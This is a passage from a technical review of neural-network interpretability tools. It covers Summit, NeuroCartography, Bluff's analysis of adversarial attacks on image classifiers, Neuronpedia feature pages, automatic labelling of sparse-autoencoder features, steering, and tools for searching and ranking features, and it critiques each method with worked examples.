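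The maximum is a worse choice for measuring influence because it removes negative contributions. Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 0 and 2 at three positions, and the filter multiplies them by −2. The contributions are −6, 0 and −4, so the maximum is 0. A second channel with activations of 1, 0 and 0 and a multiplier of 0.5 has a maximum contribution of 0.5. It ranks higher than the first channel, even though the first channel's largest effect is twelve times as strong. Summit therefore could not show, for example, that a network recognises a black bear partly because there is no brown fur to suppress the prediction.

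Positive contributions can also be misleading, because Summit finds the maximum for each input channel separately. If one channel adds 5 at some position and another subtracts 6 there, the total is negative and the network may pass nothing on from that position. Summit still records an influence of 5 for the first channel.

Hohman and colleagues report that their choice of thresholds made little difference when they used many images. Using more images reduces the effect of chance, but a channel that always falls just below the 3% or 7.5% cut-off is still left out. The researchers note that there is no agreed way to measure how much one part of a network contributes to another, and suggest that better measures could replace theirs without changing the display.

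### Grouping similar channels in NeuroCartography

If several channels respond to dogs' faces, Summit draws a separate node for each, and the user has to notice the similarity. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that groups such channels automatically. The paper also uses InceptionV1 and ImageNet, and calls channels neurons.

The program first finds the 200 images that activate each channel most strongly. It then measures the similarity *s* of two channels in the same layer by the overlap between their sets of images, using the same ratio as the Embedding Comparator. Comparing every pair would be slow, so the program uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each channel a large number of short codes that similar sets are likely to share. Channels with at least one code in common go into the same provisional group. With 2,000 codes of three numbers each,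 the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - s^3)^{2000}.$$

Two channels that share 36 of their 200 images have a similarity of about 0.1 and an 86% chance of being grouped together. If they share only 8, the chance is about 2%. The first stage can therefore group channels that share a fairly small fraction of their images, and may put channels for cars with channels for roads because cars and roads often appear in the same photographs.

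The second stage separates the channels in each group by location. For up to 100 sampled images per group, the program checks where each channel is active and computes the same overlap ratio for the positions. Channels for cars and roads should be active in different places, whereas two channels for dogs' faces should overlap. The hashing is stricter here, with 20 codes of 15 numbers each. Two channels with an overlap of 0.9 in an image are almost certain to match, while two with an overlap of 0.5 have less than a 0.1% chance. The program groups two channels if they match in just one of the images, so channels in a group may not behave alike across the whole dataset. In an experiment, most crowdworkers could recognise what the channels in a group had in common.

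The graph for a class then shows groups as well as individual channels. Park and colleagues count how often each channel is among the five most active in its layer, and average these counts over up to ten of a group's channels. They measure influence much as Summit does, then average it between groups. Grouping channels makes the graph smaller, but most of the objections to Summit's counts still apply.

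A separate map places channels together when they tend to respond to the same images, even if they detect different things. A channel for dogs' faces should therefore be near one for dogs' tails. The program gives each channel *i* a vector *V<sub>i</sub>* and collects pairs of channels that have an image in common among their top 200. For each pair, it adjusts the vectors to reduce

$$-\log \sigma(V_i \cdot V_j) - \sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[\log(1 - \sigma(V_i \cdot V_m)) + \log(1 - \sigma(V_j \cdot V_m))\big],$$

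where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) and the channels *m* are random picks from the same layer. The first term pulls the pair together, and the others push both away from the random channels. UMAP then reduces the vectors to two dimensions. Clicking a channel highlights its neighbours on the map and shows the image patches that activate them.

On this map, Park and colleagues noticed a few channels far from the rest, which turned out to respond to watermarks. They explain that a watermark can appear on a picture of anything, so these channels are often active together but are not regularly associated with cars, dogs or pineapples. The explanation is plausible, and the example patches confirm that the channels respond to watermarks. The distance on the map adds little evidence, since UMAP often exaggerates such gaps.

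The tool also has a mode called concept cascade, which needs no input image. When the user clicks a group of channels, the program sets their activations to 1 at every position and computes the effect on later layers. Activating a group for dogs' faces triggers later channels for furry dog faces, including some that are important for other breeds such as beagles. Activating an early curve detector triggers other curve detectors in later layers.

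A cascade is better evidence of an effect than a list of channels that are active together, because the program changes activations. But no photograph would make a channel equally active everywhere while its neighbours stay inactive, so the cascade shows what the connections can trigger, and the network may behave differently with a real picture of a dog. The cascade also doesn't test whether the network needs the group to recognise a Maltese dog, which would require removing the group.

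NeuroCartography can't divide a channel that responds to several unrelated things. For example, one channel in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and the program can't separate the cat responses from the car responses. *NeurFlow* (2025) addresses this by sorting the visual features that activate each neuron into groups with similar meanings, then clustering neurons by the groups they share. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) criticises the focus on classes. Its method builds a separate graph for each concept relevant to a query, so a concept can appear even if it isn't important for a particular class.

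### Normal and attacked images in Bluff

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image, often too small for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong class the network predicts. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) adapts Summit's approach to show what such attacks do inside InceptionV1. It uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in small steps towards the target class while keeping the total change below a limit. This limit is the strength of the attack, and *Bluff* uses ten strengths up to 0.5.

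The user selects an original class and a target class, such as giant panda and armadillo. The program compares normal images of both classes with panda images that the attack has made the network classify as armadillos. As in Summit, it takes each channel's maximum activation in each image, but it then takes the median across images instead of a count. Medians make it easier to compare sets of different sizes and are less sensitive to extreme values. In each layer, the program keeps the ten most important channels for each normal class and the five most important for each attack strength.

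Position and colour indicate each channel's role. Green channels are important only for the original class, blue only for the target class and orange for both. Red channels are important only for the attacked images. The program also computes how much the attack raises or lowers each channel:

$$\text{excitation} = \text{median}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{median}_{\text{normal}}.$$

A negative value means the attack inhibits the channel. The median can hide changes that affect fewer than half the images. If a channel's maximum is 1 in each of five images and an attack raises it to 9 in two of them, the median is still 1 and the excitation is 0.

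In the panda example, the attack activates a channel for brown birds, perhaps because armadillos are also small, round and brown. This channel feeds later ones for scales, bumps and mesh. In another example, the attack makes the network mistake diamondback snakes for vine snakes. It activates channels for blue objects, including blue birds, even though vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues suggest that the blue channels give the attack another way to activate the channels for green leaves and bumps, which normally help the network recognise vine snakes.

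Bluff's comparison is better controlled than Summit's tench scenario. An attacked panda image is nearly identical to the original, so a large difference in their activations must come from the attack. But an attack changes many channels at once, and Bluff does not show which of them caused the wrong answer. Its measure of influence also ignores negative contributions. Das and colleagues argue that this filters out connections without influence, but it also filters out strongly negative connections, which do have influence. These could matter because an attack may work partly by suppressing evidence for the original class.

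In the tool's Compare Attacks mode, each channel has an inner and an outer rectangle. The program colours the inner one if a weaker attack strongly activates the channel, and the outer one if a stronger attack does. The researchers compared attack strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 for three pairs of classes and counted the red channels.

| Original and target class | Red channels, weaker attack | Red channels, stronger attack |
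|---|---|---|
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Giant panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

For the diamondbacks, the red channels respond to spiders' legs, blue birds and car bonnets, among other things. Das and colleagues conclude that weaker attacks combine many unrelated features, a tactic they call "death by a thousand cuts".

The difference is large in all three cases, but it could have other causes. The program selects a limited number of top channels for each attack. A stronger attack may push more of the target class's channels into that selection, leaving less room for red ones, even if it activates just as many unrelated channels. The two sets of images may also differ, because the program includes only successful attacks, and a weak attack probably succeeds mostly on photographs that were already hard for the network to classify. Comparing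 only the photographs on which both attacks succeeded would remove this second explanation.

Das and colleagues suggest that developers could defend a network by blocking the routes that attacks exploit. They planned to let users delete channels in Bluff and see how the prediction changes. This would test both the defence and their explanations. If the network still mistook the attacked diamondbacks for vine snakes after a user deleted the blue channels, the attack would not depend on the blue route.

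## Pages that describe a single language-model feature

The thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder come without names. A feature page describes one of them on a single screen, showing texts that activate it, how strongly and how often it activates, which words it makes the model more likely to write, and a proposed label. The user decides whether the label fits, and can often test it by entering new text or changing the feature's activation.

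### From Anthropic's browser to Neuronpedia

The design comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, and published a browser with a page for every feature. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the paper's examples come from one with 4,096. A second display showed every feature active on each token of 25 sample texts.

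McDougall (2024) released open-source code for producing both kinds of display in *SAE Visualizer*. Decode Research extended it into *SAEDashboard*, which can generate feature pages in large numbers. Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing the insides of language models. A member of its team commented on the *sae-vis announcement post* that they had used McDougall's code extensively to generate pages.

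Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia for volunteers to write explanations of individual neurons. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes its shift to SAEs, beginning with those for the small model GPT-2. The site held 4 terabytes of data when *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of its code. By autumn 2026, it held more than 5 terabytes, covered 40 models, and let users search 50 million features and other vectors. The models range from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, but none is a closed commercial model such as Claude. Users can also test features on their own text, steer models, trace the computation behind an answer, or retrieve data through a programming interface. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million ordinary neurons from 10 models.

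Anthropic still uses pages of this kind. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) call the company's feature display "an essential tool" and describe a similar display for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

### Examples from strong to weak

Neuronpedia's page for feature 983 in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2b, labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics", is a typical example. A program ran the model on passages from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and recorded the feature's activation on every token. The top-activating examples are the passages with the highest values. They are good evidence of what activates the feature most strongly, but the feature is active on about 3,000 of the 4.7 million tokens in the full set of passages (0.064%), so a list of the top 20 would cover less than 1% of its activations.

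Weaker examples can look quite different from the top ones. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. A user who read only the top examples might assume that any activation means Arabic, and would be wrong about three out of four of the weakest ones. But 25% is nearly 200 times Arabic's share of the training data, so a weak activation is still useful evidence of Arabic.

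Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have just one if people look only at the strongest examples. To avoid this, they divided the feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each. Neuronpedia also provides examples from different activation levels, according to Li and colleagues' description of the data behind ConceptViz.

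The activation histogram shows how many tokens fall into each range of activation values, giving each token equal weight. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.5 on 900 tokens and 8 on another 100. The weak activations make up 90% of the tokens but only 36% of the total activation (450 of 1,250). When Bricken and colleagues weighted the histogram for the Arabic feature by activation, most of the total came from Arabic text. This weighting makes sense in their one-layer model because a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that the argument is less secure for models with more layers.

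Neither the examples nor the histogram shows where the feature should have activated but did not. To measure that, the researchers needed an independent way to identify Arabic, so they used the ranges of character codes assigned to Arabic script. The correlation between this measure and the feature's activation was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. The same check would be harder for a feature that responds to plants, because no equally simple rule can identify every text about them.

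### Words that a feature raises or lowers

Another part of the page lists the words that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. A language model ends its computation by multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix *W<sub>U</sub>*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores called logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If *d* is the feature's direction, taken from its column in the SAE's decoder, the page computes

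$$\ell = W_U\,d.$$

Each entry of *ℓ* is the dot product of *d* with one token's row. If *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and the row for "plant" is (2, 1), the entry for "plant" is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A row of (−1, 0) gives −0.6, so the feature would make that token less likely.

The ten tokens that feature 983 raises most are all forms of "plant", with scores from 1.99 to 2.47. The tokens it lowers most have no obvious theme and include "Weiner", "Sonne" and "ButterKnife", all at about −0.7. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the small scores in their lists to interference between features that share neurons, and the lowered tokens here may have a similar cause.

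This list does not depend on any choice of texts, because the program computes it from the weights alone. But multiplying the direction by *W<sub>U</sub>* skips the 21 layers after layer 4, which may change or cancel the effect. The list is more reliable in a one-layer model, which has no later layers to skip. Bricken and colleagues also checked the list by removing the Arabic feature's contribution while the model processed Arabic text, and the model then predicted the Arabic tokens less well.

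The words a feature promotes can differ from the text that activates it. A Neuronpedia page for a layer 20 feature labelled as referring to plants lists "life" and "species" among the words it promotes most, perhaps because they often follow "plant". Another Neuronpedia page, for a cross-layer transcoder feature labelled "plant", lists forms of "plant" as the words it suppresses most. This feature may help the model avoid repeating the word, but the page does not show whether it does. Promoted words that match a label support it, but a mismatch does not refute a label that describes only what activates the feature.

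### Automatic explanations and their scores

Fifty million features are too many to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote the one for feature 983. In *np_max-act-logits*, one of Neuronpedia's newer methods, the labelling model receives the 24 tokens around each peak activation, the token at the peak and the ten words whose scores the feature raises most. Users can vote on a label or add their own. The research group EleutherAI found that language models' explanations resembled people's. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

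The layer-20 plant feature has three labels:

- "references to plants and plant-related terminology"
- "'plant' followed by various related words"
- "plant life and science"

The three models' labels differ in meaning, though a user could easily miss this. The second label would fit "plant manager" and "plant closure", but the third would not.

A score can help choose between labels. Bricken and colleagues had Claude write an explanation of a feature, then predict the feature's activation on new tokens from the explanation alone. Each feature had 60 text samples of nine tokens, which gave 540 predictions. They compared these with the true activations using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Without ties, it is

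$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between a token's two ranks and *n* is the number of tokens. If the true activations of four tokens are 1, 2, 5 and 9 and the predictions are 2, 1, 6 and 8, only the first two swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect ordering scores 1.

What a label's score measures depends on the test texts. An earlier procedure compared a feature's strongest examples with random texts, most of which don't activate the feature. The labels "plants" and "the word 'plant'" might both score well on that test, because either one separates the top examples from random text. Bricken and colleagues took half of their samples from across the activation range and reweighted the samples to compensate, so weaker activations counted too.

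Even a good score does not show that the model uses the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the explanation scores were similar to those from trained models. Bricken and colleagues had run a smaller check of this kind by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others. Single-token features are easy to describe, which may be one reason why random networks can score well.

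A feature's effects on the output provide a separate check, because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the model later uses them. Bricken and colleagues also asked a language model to use each label to predict whether the feature would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence that a feature has a role in the model than a score based on activations alone, though the predictions for features were still wrong 26% of the time.

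### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Patterns that look convincing in top examples can also disappear when the dataset changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older language model, by representing each sentence as 768 numbers from the model's final layer. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

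On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top examples were sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, its top examples described characters taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A user who had seen only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron with confidence.

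To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top examples for a randomly selected neuron, the top examples for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

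| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern | The two disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in the random sentences, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. But they found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, so a pattern in a direction's top examples is weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything. They also found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

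Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest points in any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each one. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others, with one finding 1.6 per direction and another 0.56. A few unusual sentences appeared repeatedly, and the most distant 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. However, the illusion remained when the researchers left those sentences out.

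Some directions had a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce. A random order would show a steady rise or fall in one dataset about 1.7% of the time, and almost never in all four.

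Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. The same advice applies to SAE features, because a feature page normally takes all its examples from one dataset. The page for feature 983 uses the Pile, while a Neuronpedia page for a Gemma 3 feature uses chat data. Differences between the two pages may come from the texts rather than the features. One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to abbreviations for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations and is active on 0.02% of tokens in the Pile, which contains many scientific papers. It might have hardly any examples in chat data.

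Later work on SAEs has partly addressed the illusion. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one researcher on the team scored neurons and features at different activation levels without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This suggests that one label fits a feature over more of its range than it fits a neuron, at least on the same kind of text. Heap and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Like the finding about random directions, they show that people or programs can describe activations well even when there is no learned meaning behind them. A closer repetition of the BERT experiment would collect a feature's top examples from several datasets, have people label each list separately and then compare the labels.

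### Missing context and overlapping features

A feature page usually shows only a few tokens around each activation, so a snippet may leave out the words that caused it. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that if a user copies a snippet into the box for testing text, the activations may not match those on the page. The user might then blame the label or the SAE when the mismatch comes from the missing context.

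Labels can have the same fault, since a labelling model given only 24 tokens can't identify a cause outside them. The passages on the page for feature 983 are also only 128 tokens long, although its SAE has a listed context size of 1,024, so the examples can't include a response to something 500 tokens earlier. Showing the entire passage helps if it is long enough. The user can then delete earlier sentences one at a time in the test box and see which deletion changes the activation.

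Another difficulty is that several features may share what a person would consider one concept. Bricken and colleagues found features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more, an effect they call feature splitting. Of the three, one responded more strongly to letters, another responded more strongly to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Someone who opened only the letter feature's page could wrongly conclude that the model does not recognise digits in base64. In one of the larger SAEs, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

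Splitting can also leave gaps in a feature's activations. In a sample of Arabic text, the main Arabic feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases that a more general one would be expected to cover. The general feature's page gives no sign of this because its top examples don't show the missing cases.

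Users can look for the missing cases by viewing all the features active on one text, as in the second display of Anthropic's browser. Neuronpedia's pages also have a panel for the features with the most similar directions. Comparing SAEs of different sizes helps too. In its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* documentation, Google describes SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million features and suggests using Neuronpedia to get a sense of what each size contains. Google generally recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 features. No size is sure to match the model's own concepts, and Bricken and colleagues suspect there may be no single correct number of features.

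### A factory among the plants

ConceptViz, by Li and colleagues, has a plot that helps users find examples that do not fit a feature's label. For each sampled passage, the program takes the feature's highest activation and measures the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the label. It then ranks the passages on both measures and plots similarity rank on the horizontal axis and activation rank on the vertical axis.

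If the label is good, the passages should lie near the diagonal, because the closer a passage is in meaning to the label, the more strongly it should activate the feature. A passage in the upper left activates the feature strongly but is far from the label in meaning, so the label may be too narrow. A passage in the lower right is close to the label in meaning but hardly activates the feature, so the label may be too broad.

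In one usage scenario, a user examined feature 983 and noticed a point with high activation and low similarity, from a passage where "plant" meant a factory. The user then entered new text containing the word, and the results were consistent with this finding. The label "references to plants" was therefore incomplete. The user could not have found this from the list of raised words, because "plant" is spelled the same in both senses. Another Neuronpedia page, for a different plant feature, lists the German word "Pflanzen" among the raised words. "Pflanzen" means living plants and not factories, so this feature's effect seems to depend more on meaning than on spelling.

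The plot works best for choosing which passages to read. An embedding describes a whole passage, but a feature may respond to a single token. A report of a court case that mentions a houseplant once would have low similarity to the label even though the label fits that word. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, because some passage must come last even if all of them fit the label well.

The test box lets a user check more precisely whether a feature detects the word "plant" or the idea of vegetation. The user could enter "The plant needs water" and "The plant needs workers", then a sentence about ferns and shrubs that does not contain "plant". If the feature responds equally to the first two but not to the third, it probably detects the word. If it responds to the first and third but not the second, it probably detects vegetation. Testing several sentences of each kind would make the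 result more reliable.

### Steering as a check on the label

Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model writes. With *h* for the activations at the feature's layer, *d* for its direction and *s* for a strength that the user chooses, the program replaces *h* with

$$h' = h + s\,d$$

and lets the model continue from there. A positive *s* strengthens the feature's influence, and a negative *s* works against it.

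Li and colleagues describe a user who steered feature 983 with the prompt "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". A higher strength produced more text about plants, and a negative strength shifted the text towards the surroundings and emotions. The user concluded that the feature relates to both the word "plant" and its botanical meaning. The experiment supports a causal link with plants, but it can't show how much of the botanical meaning comes from the feature, because the prompt already mentioned a garden. A prompt about a car company would have been more informative, since the model could have continued it with either factories or flowers.

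The same problem affects the paper's other scenario. Given the prompt "My favorite hero is", the model produced names such as "Dr. Strange" when a superhero feature was steered. That result fits the feature's label, but it would also fit a second feature that responds to characters from entertainment franchises. The user told the two features apart by entering text. The second feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend.

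A match between a feature's label and the model's output is more convincing when the prompt is unrelated to the label. Bricken and colleagues prompted their small model with the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence it would normally continue, and held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. They report that the text generated in experiments like this matched their interpretations of the features. But holding a feature at its maximum on every token is an extreme change, and the model may respond in ways it never would to ordinary text.

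Strong negative steering can also push a feature to a value the SAE can never produce. If the feature's activation is 2 and the user subtracts 10, the result corresponds to an activation of −8. Ablation avoids this by subtracting only the 2, so it is a better test of what the feature normally contributes, but it works only on text that activates the feature.

Steering can also affect other features. Bricken and colleagues found that related features have similar directions. If two directions are 30 degrees apart, moving the activations 10 units along one also moves them about 8.7 units along the other. An increase in text about plants could therefore come partly from a neighbouring feature for gardens or species. To test a specific label, a researcher could steer with the feature, its closest neighbours and random directions of the same length, using the same prompts each time. People who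 did not know which direction had produced each text would try to match the texts to the labels. If they often confused the feature with its neighbours, the steering effect would be too broad to confirm the label.

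## Finding the relevant feature among thousands or millions

A feature page helps only once the user has picked a feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) points out that Neuronpedia gives little guidance on which of thousands of features to inspect, and that researchers who check features by hand typically look at about a hundred. That is 0.6% of an SAE with 16,384 features. To narrow the search, a user can type in a concept, rank features by the mistakes that accompany them, or browse a map that starts with a few representative features and adds the rest on demand.

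### Searching for a concept

ConceptViz starts from a word or phrase. A text-embedding model converts the query and every feature's automatic explanation into vectors of 3,072 numbers, and the program compares each explanation with the query by cosine similarity. Gemma-2-2b has a separate SAE for each of its 26 layers, so the program also recommends which SAE to look in. It finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 explanations closest to the query across all the layers, counts how many of them belong to each SAE, and ranks the SAEs on each count. The recommendation depends on the average of the three ranks:

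$$\text{AvgRank} = \frac{r_{10} + r_{100} + r_{1000}}{3}.$$

Suppose two of the SAEs have these results:

| | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 4 features, rank 1 | 8 features, rank 3 | 70 features, rank 2 | 2 |
| SAE B | 1 feature, rank 4 | 15 features, rank 1 | 90 features, rank 1 | 2 |

The averages are equal, but SAE A has four of the ten closest matches and SAE B has only one. A is the better starting point for finding the single best feature, though B may be better for studying a whole family of related features. ConceptViz lists the three results separately for each layer, so users can see this difference if they check those results as well as the recommendation.

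Ranks also don't reflect the size of a lead, so 4 features against 3 counts the same as 9 against 1. At most ten SAEs can have a feature in the top ten, so at least 16 of the 26 tie at zero. And counting favours SAEs that split a concept into many features. If one SAE has five narrow features for plants and another has a single good one, the first will rank higher.

The results also depend on how the user words the query. In Li and colleagues' scenario that led to feature 983, the user typed "plant", and GPT-4o suggested a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". A chart of the 2,000 closest explanations showed higher similarities for the longer query, so the user adopted it. But the longer query may have scored higher partly because it is worded like an explanation. It also narrowed the search to agriculture, which makes a feature for power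 plants or factories harder to find.

After choosing the SAE for layer 4, the user moved to a map of its features, which UMAP had arranged by the embeddings of their explanations. A red pin marks the query's position. The program groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on the zoom level, and labels each cluster with five keywords. The user zoomed in on a region labelled as scientific, passed through clusters about food, and found feature 983 in an environmental cluster.

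This kind of search misses any feature whose explanation doesn't mention the concept, so an empty result doesn't show that the model lacks such a feature. A successful search can be more informative. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a similar search of an image model's features that found some for depth and perspective, which earlier researchers had thought were unique to another model, DINOv2. The paper calls this result anecdotal, but one feature that really responds to depth is enough to refute a claim of uniqueness.

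Users can avoid relying on explanations by entering a prompt about the concept and listing the features that activate most strongly on it. This was the main search strategy in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024. In an SAE with about 34 million features, these five had the highest activations on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge":

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
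- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, across languages
- the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

All five features are relevant to the prompt, but each responds to something different, and the activations alone don't show what. The researchers still relied on automatic explanations to get a quick sense of each feature. A second prompt about the Brooklyn Bridge would help, because features specific to the Golden Gate should drop out of the list.

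ConceptViz includes a version of this method. In the superhero scenario, the user selected names such as "Superman" and "Batman" in a test sentence, and the program highlighted other features that activate on the same tokens. Three of them were in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific, which made the user doubt that they were closely related to superheroes. The user opened one, feature 12945, and its strongest examples had no common theme. Checking the examples was important because a superhero feature with a wrong explanation could also have been in the medical cluster.

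The features that detect a concept in the input may not be the ones that make the model write about it, which matters to users who want to steer the model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that few features do both well, and that steering worked two to three times better after the researchers filtered out features with little effect on the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAEs came close to LoRA, an efficient way of retraining a model, on the steering benchmark AxBench when the features were suitably selected and labelled. The closest match to a query is therefore only a candidate for steering until the user has tested its effect.

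### Ranking features by the model's mistakes

SAEfarer, the tool by Kerrigan and colleagues for text classifiers, ranks features without using explanations. For each feature, the program collects the texts in which at least one token activates it. It then builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model predicted each class for texts of each true class. The user chooses a predicted class *p* and a true class *t*, and the program ranks the features by

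$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{activating texts with prediction } p \text{ and true class } t}{\text{all activating texts}}.$$

In the news example, choosing Business as the prediction and Sci/Tech as the true class brings up features that often occur with that mistake. The user can set either class to "Any", or to "Different", which means any class other than the one selected. Combining "Any" and "Different" ranks features by their overall error rate.

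The score doesn't account for how many texts it is based on. A feature with 30 errors in 200 texts scores 15%, while one with 2 errors in 4 texts scores 50% and goes to the top. If 5% of all the articles had this error, a random set of 200 would contain 30 or more errors less than once in a million draws, so the first feature is almost certainly connected with the error in some way. A random set of 4 would contain 2 or more about 1.4% of the time. Among 1,000 features that each activate on 4 texts, about 14 would reach 50% by luck alone, and all of them would rank above the feature with 30 errors. With four classes, there are also twelve different mistakes to rank by, and each ranking can put more features at the top by luck.

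SAEfarer's table has filtering controls and shows each feature's activation rate, the percentage of texts that activate it. Ignoring every feature with fewer than, say, 50 texts would remove the misleading 2 in 4. But this also removes rare features that really are connected with mistakes, and Kerrigan and colleagues do not recommend a minimum. A gentler solution would be to pull small samples towards the overall error rate, for example by adding 20 imaginary texts with the average number of errors to each feature. At an overall rate of 5%, that means adding one error:

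$$\frac{30 + 1}{200 + 20} \approx 14.1\%, \qquad \frac{2 + 1}{4 + 20} = 12.5\%.$$

The first feature now ranks higher, and the second stays on the list. A feature with 10 errors in 10 texts would score about 37% and rank above both.

The ranking also favours features that activate mostly on Sci/Tech articles, because each score is a share of all the articles a feature activates on, not just the Sci/Tech ones. Suppose features A and B each activate on 200 articles. All of A's articles are Sci/Tech, and the model labels 30 of them Business. Only 40 of B's are Sci/Tech, and the model labels 20 of those Business. A scores 15% and B scores 10%, even though the model gets half of the Sci/Tech articles wrong when B is active. Users can spot this in the confusion matrix on each feature's page, which can also be coloured to highlight differences from the whole dataset.

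When SAEfarer ranks features by the model's errors, it counts a text in full even if the text barely activates the feature. Kerrigan and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations concern the Space Shuttle, but whose weaker ones include the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise* and a passage in which someone is "shuttled" from place to place. If the model made mistakes on the weakly activating texts, the feature would rank highly for errors that had nothing to do with spacecraft. The researchers suggest giving more weight to strong activations in future rankings.

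### Browsing from coarse to fine

Concept search and error ranking both require the user to know what to look for. *Concept Explorer*, the tool in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, is for users who want to find out what kinds of features there are. It first shows a few representative features, called landmarks. When the user selects some of them, it displays the features they represent.

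The landmarks come from a method that Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAP*, developed by adding levels of detail to UMAP. The program simulates random walks along UMAP's weighted links between nearest neighbours, with the chance of stepping from item *i* to item *j* equal to

$$T_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_{m \in N(i)} p_{im}},$$

where *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the link and *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of *i*. The researchers recommend ten walks of ten steps from every item. The items where the most walks end become the landmarks for the level above, and the user decides how many to keep.

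To arrange the landmarks, the program sends out more walks from the other items. When a walk reaches a landmark *u*, the item it started from joins that landmark's set *R<sub>u</sub>*. Two landmarks are similar if many items belong to both sets:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{|R_u \cap R_v|}{\max_w |R_w|}.$$

If two landmarks have 12 items in common and the largest set in the level has 40, their distance is 1 − 12/40 = 0.7. UMAP then computes a layout from these distances. The program can repeat the process on the landmarks to add a coarser level.

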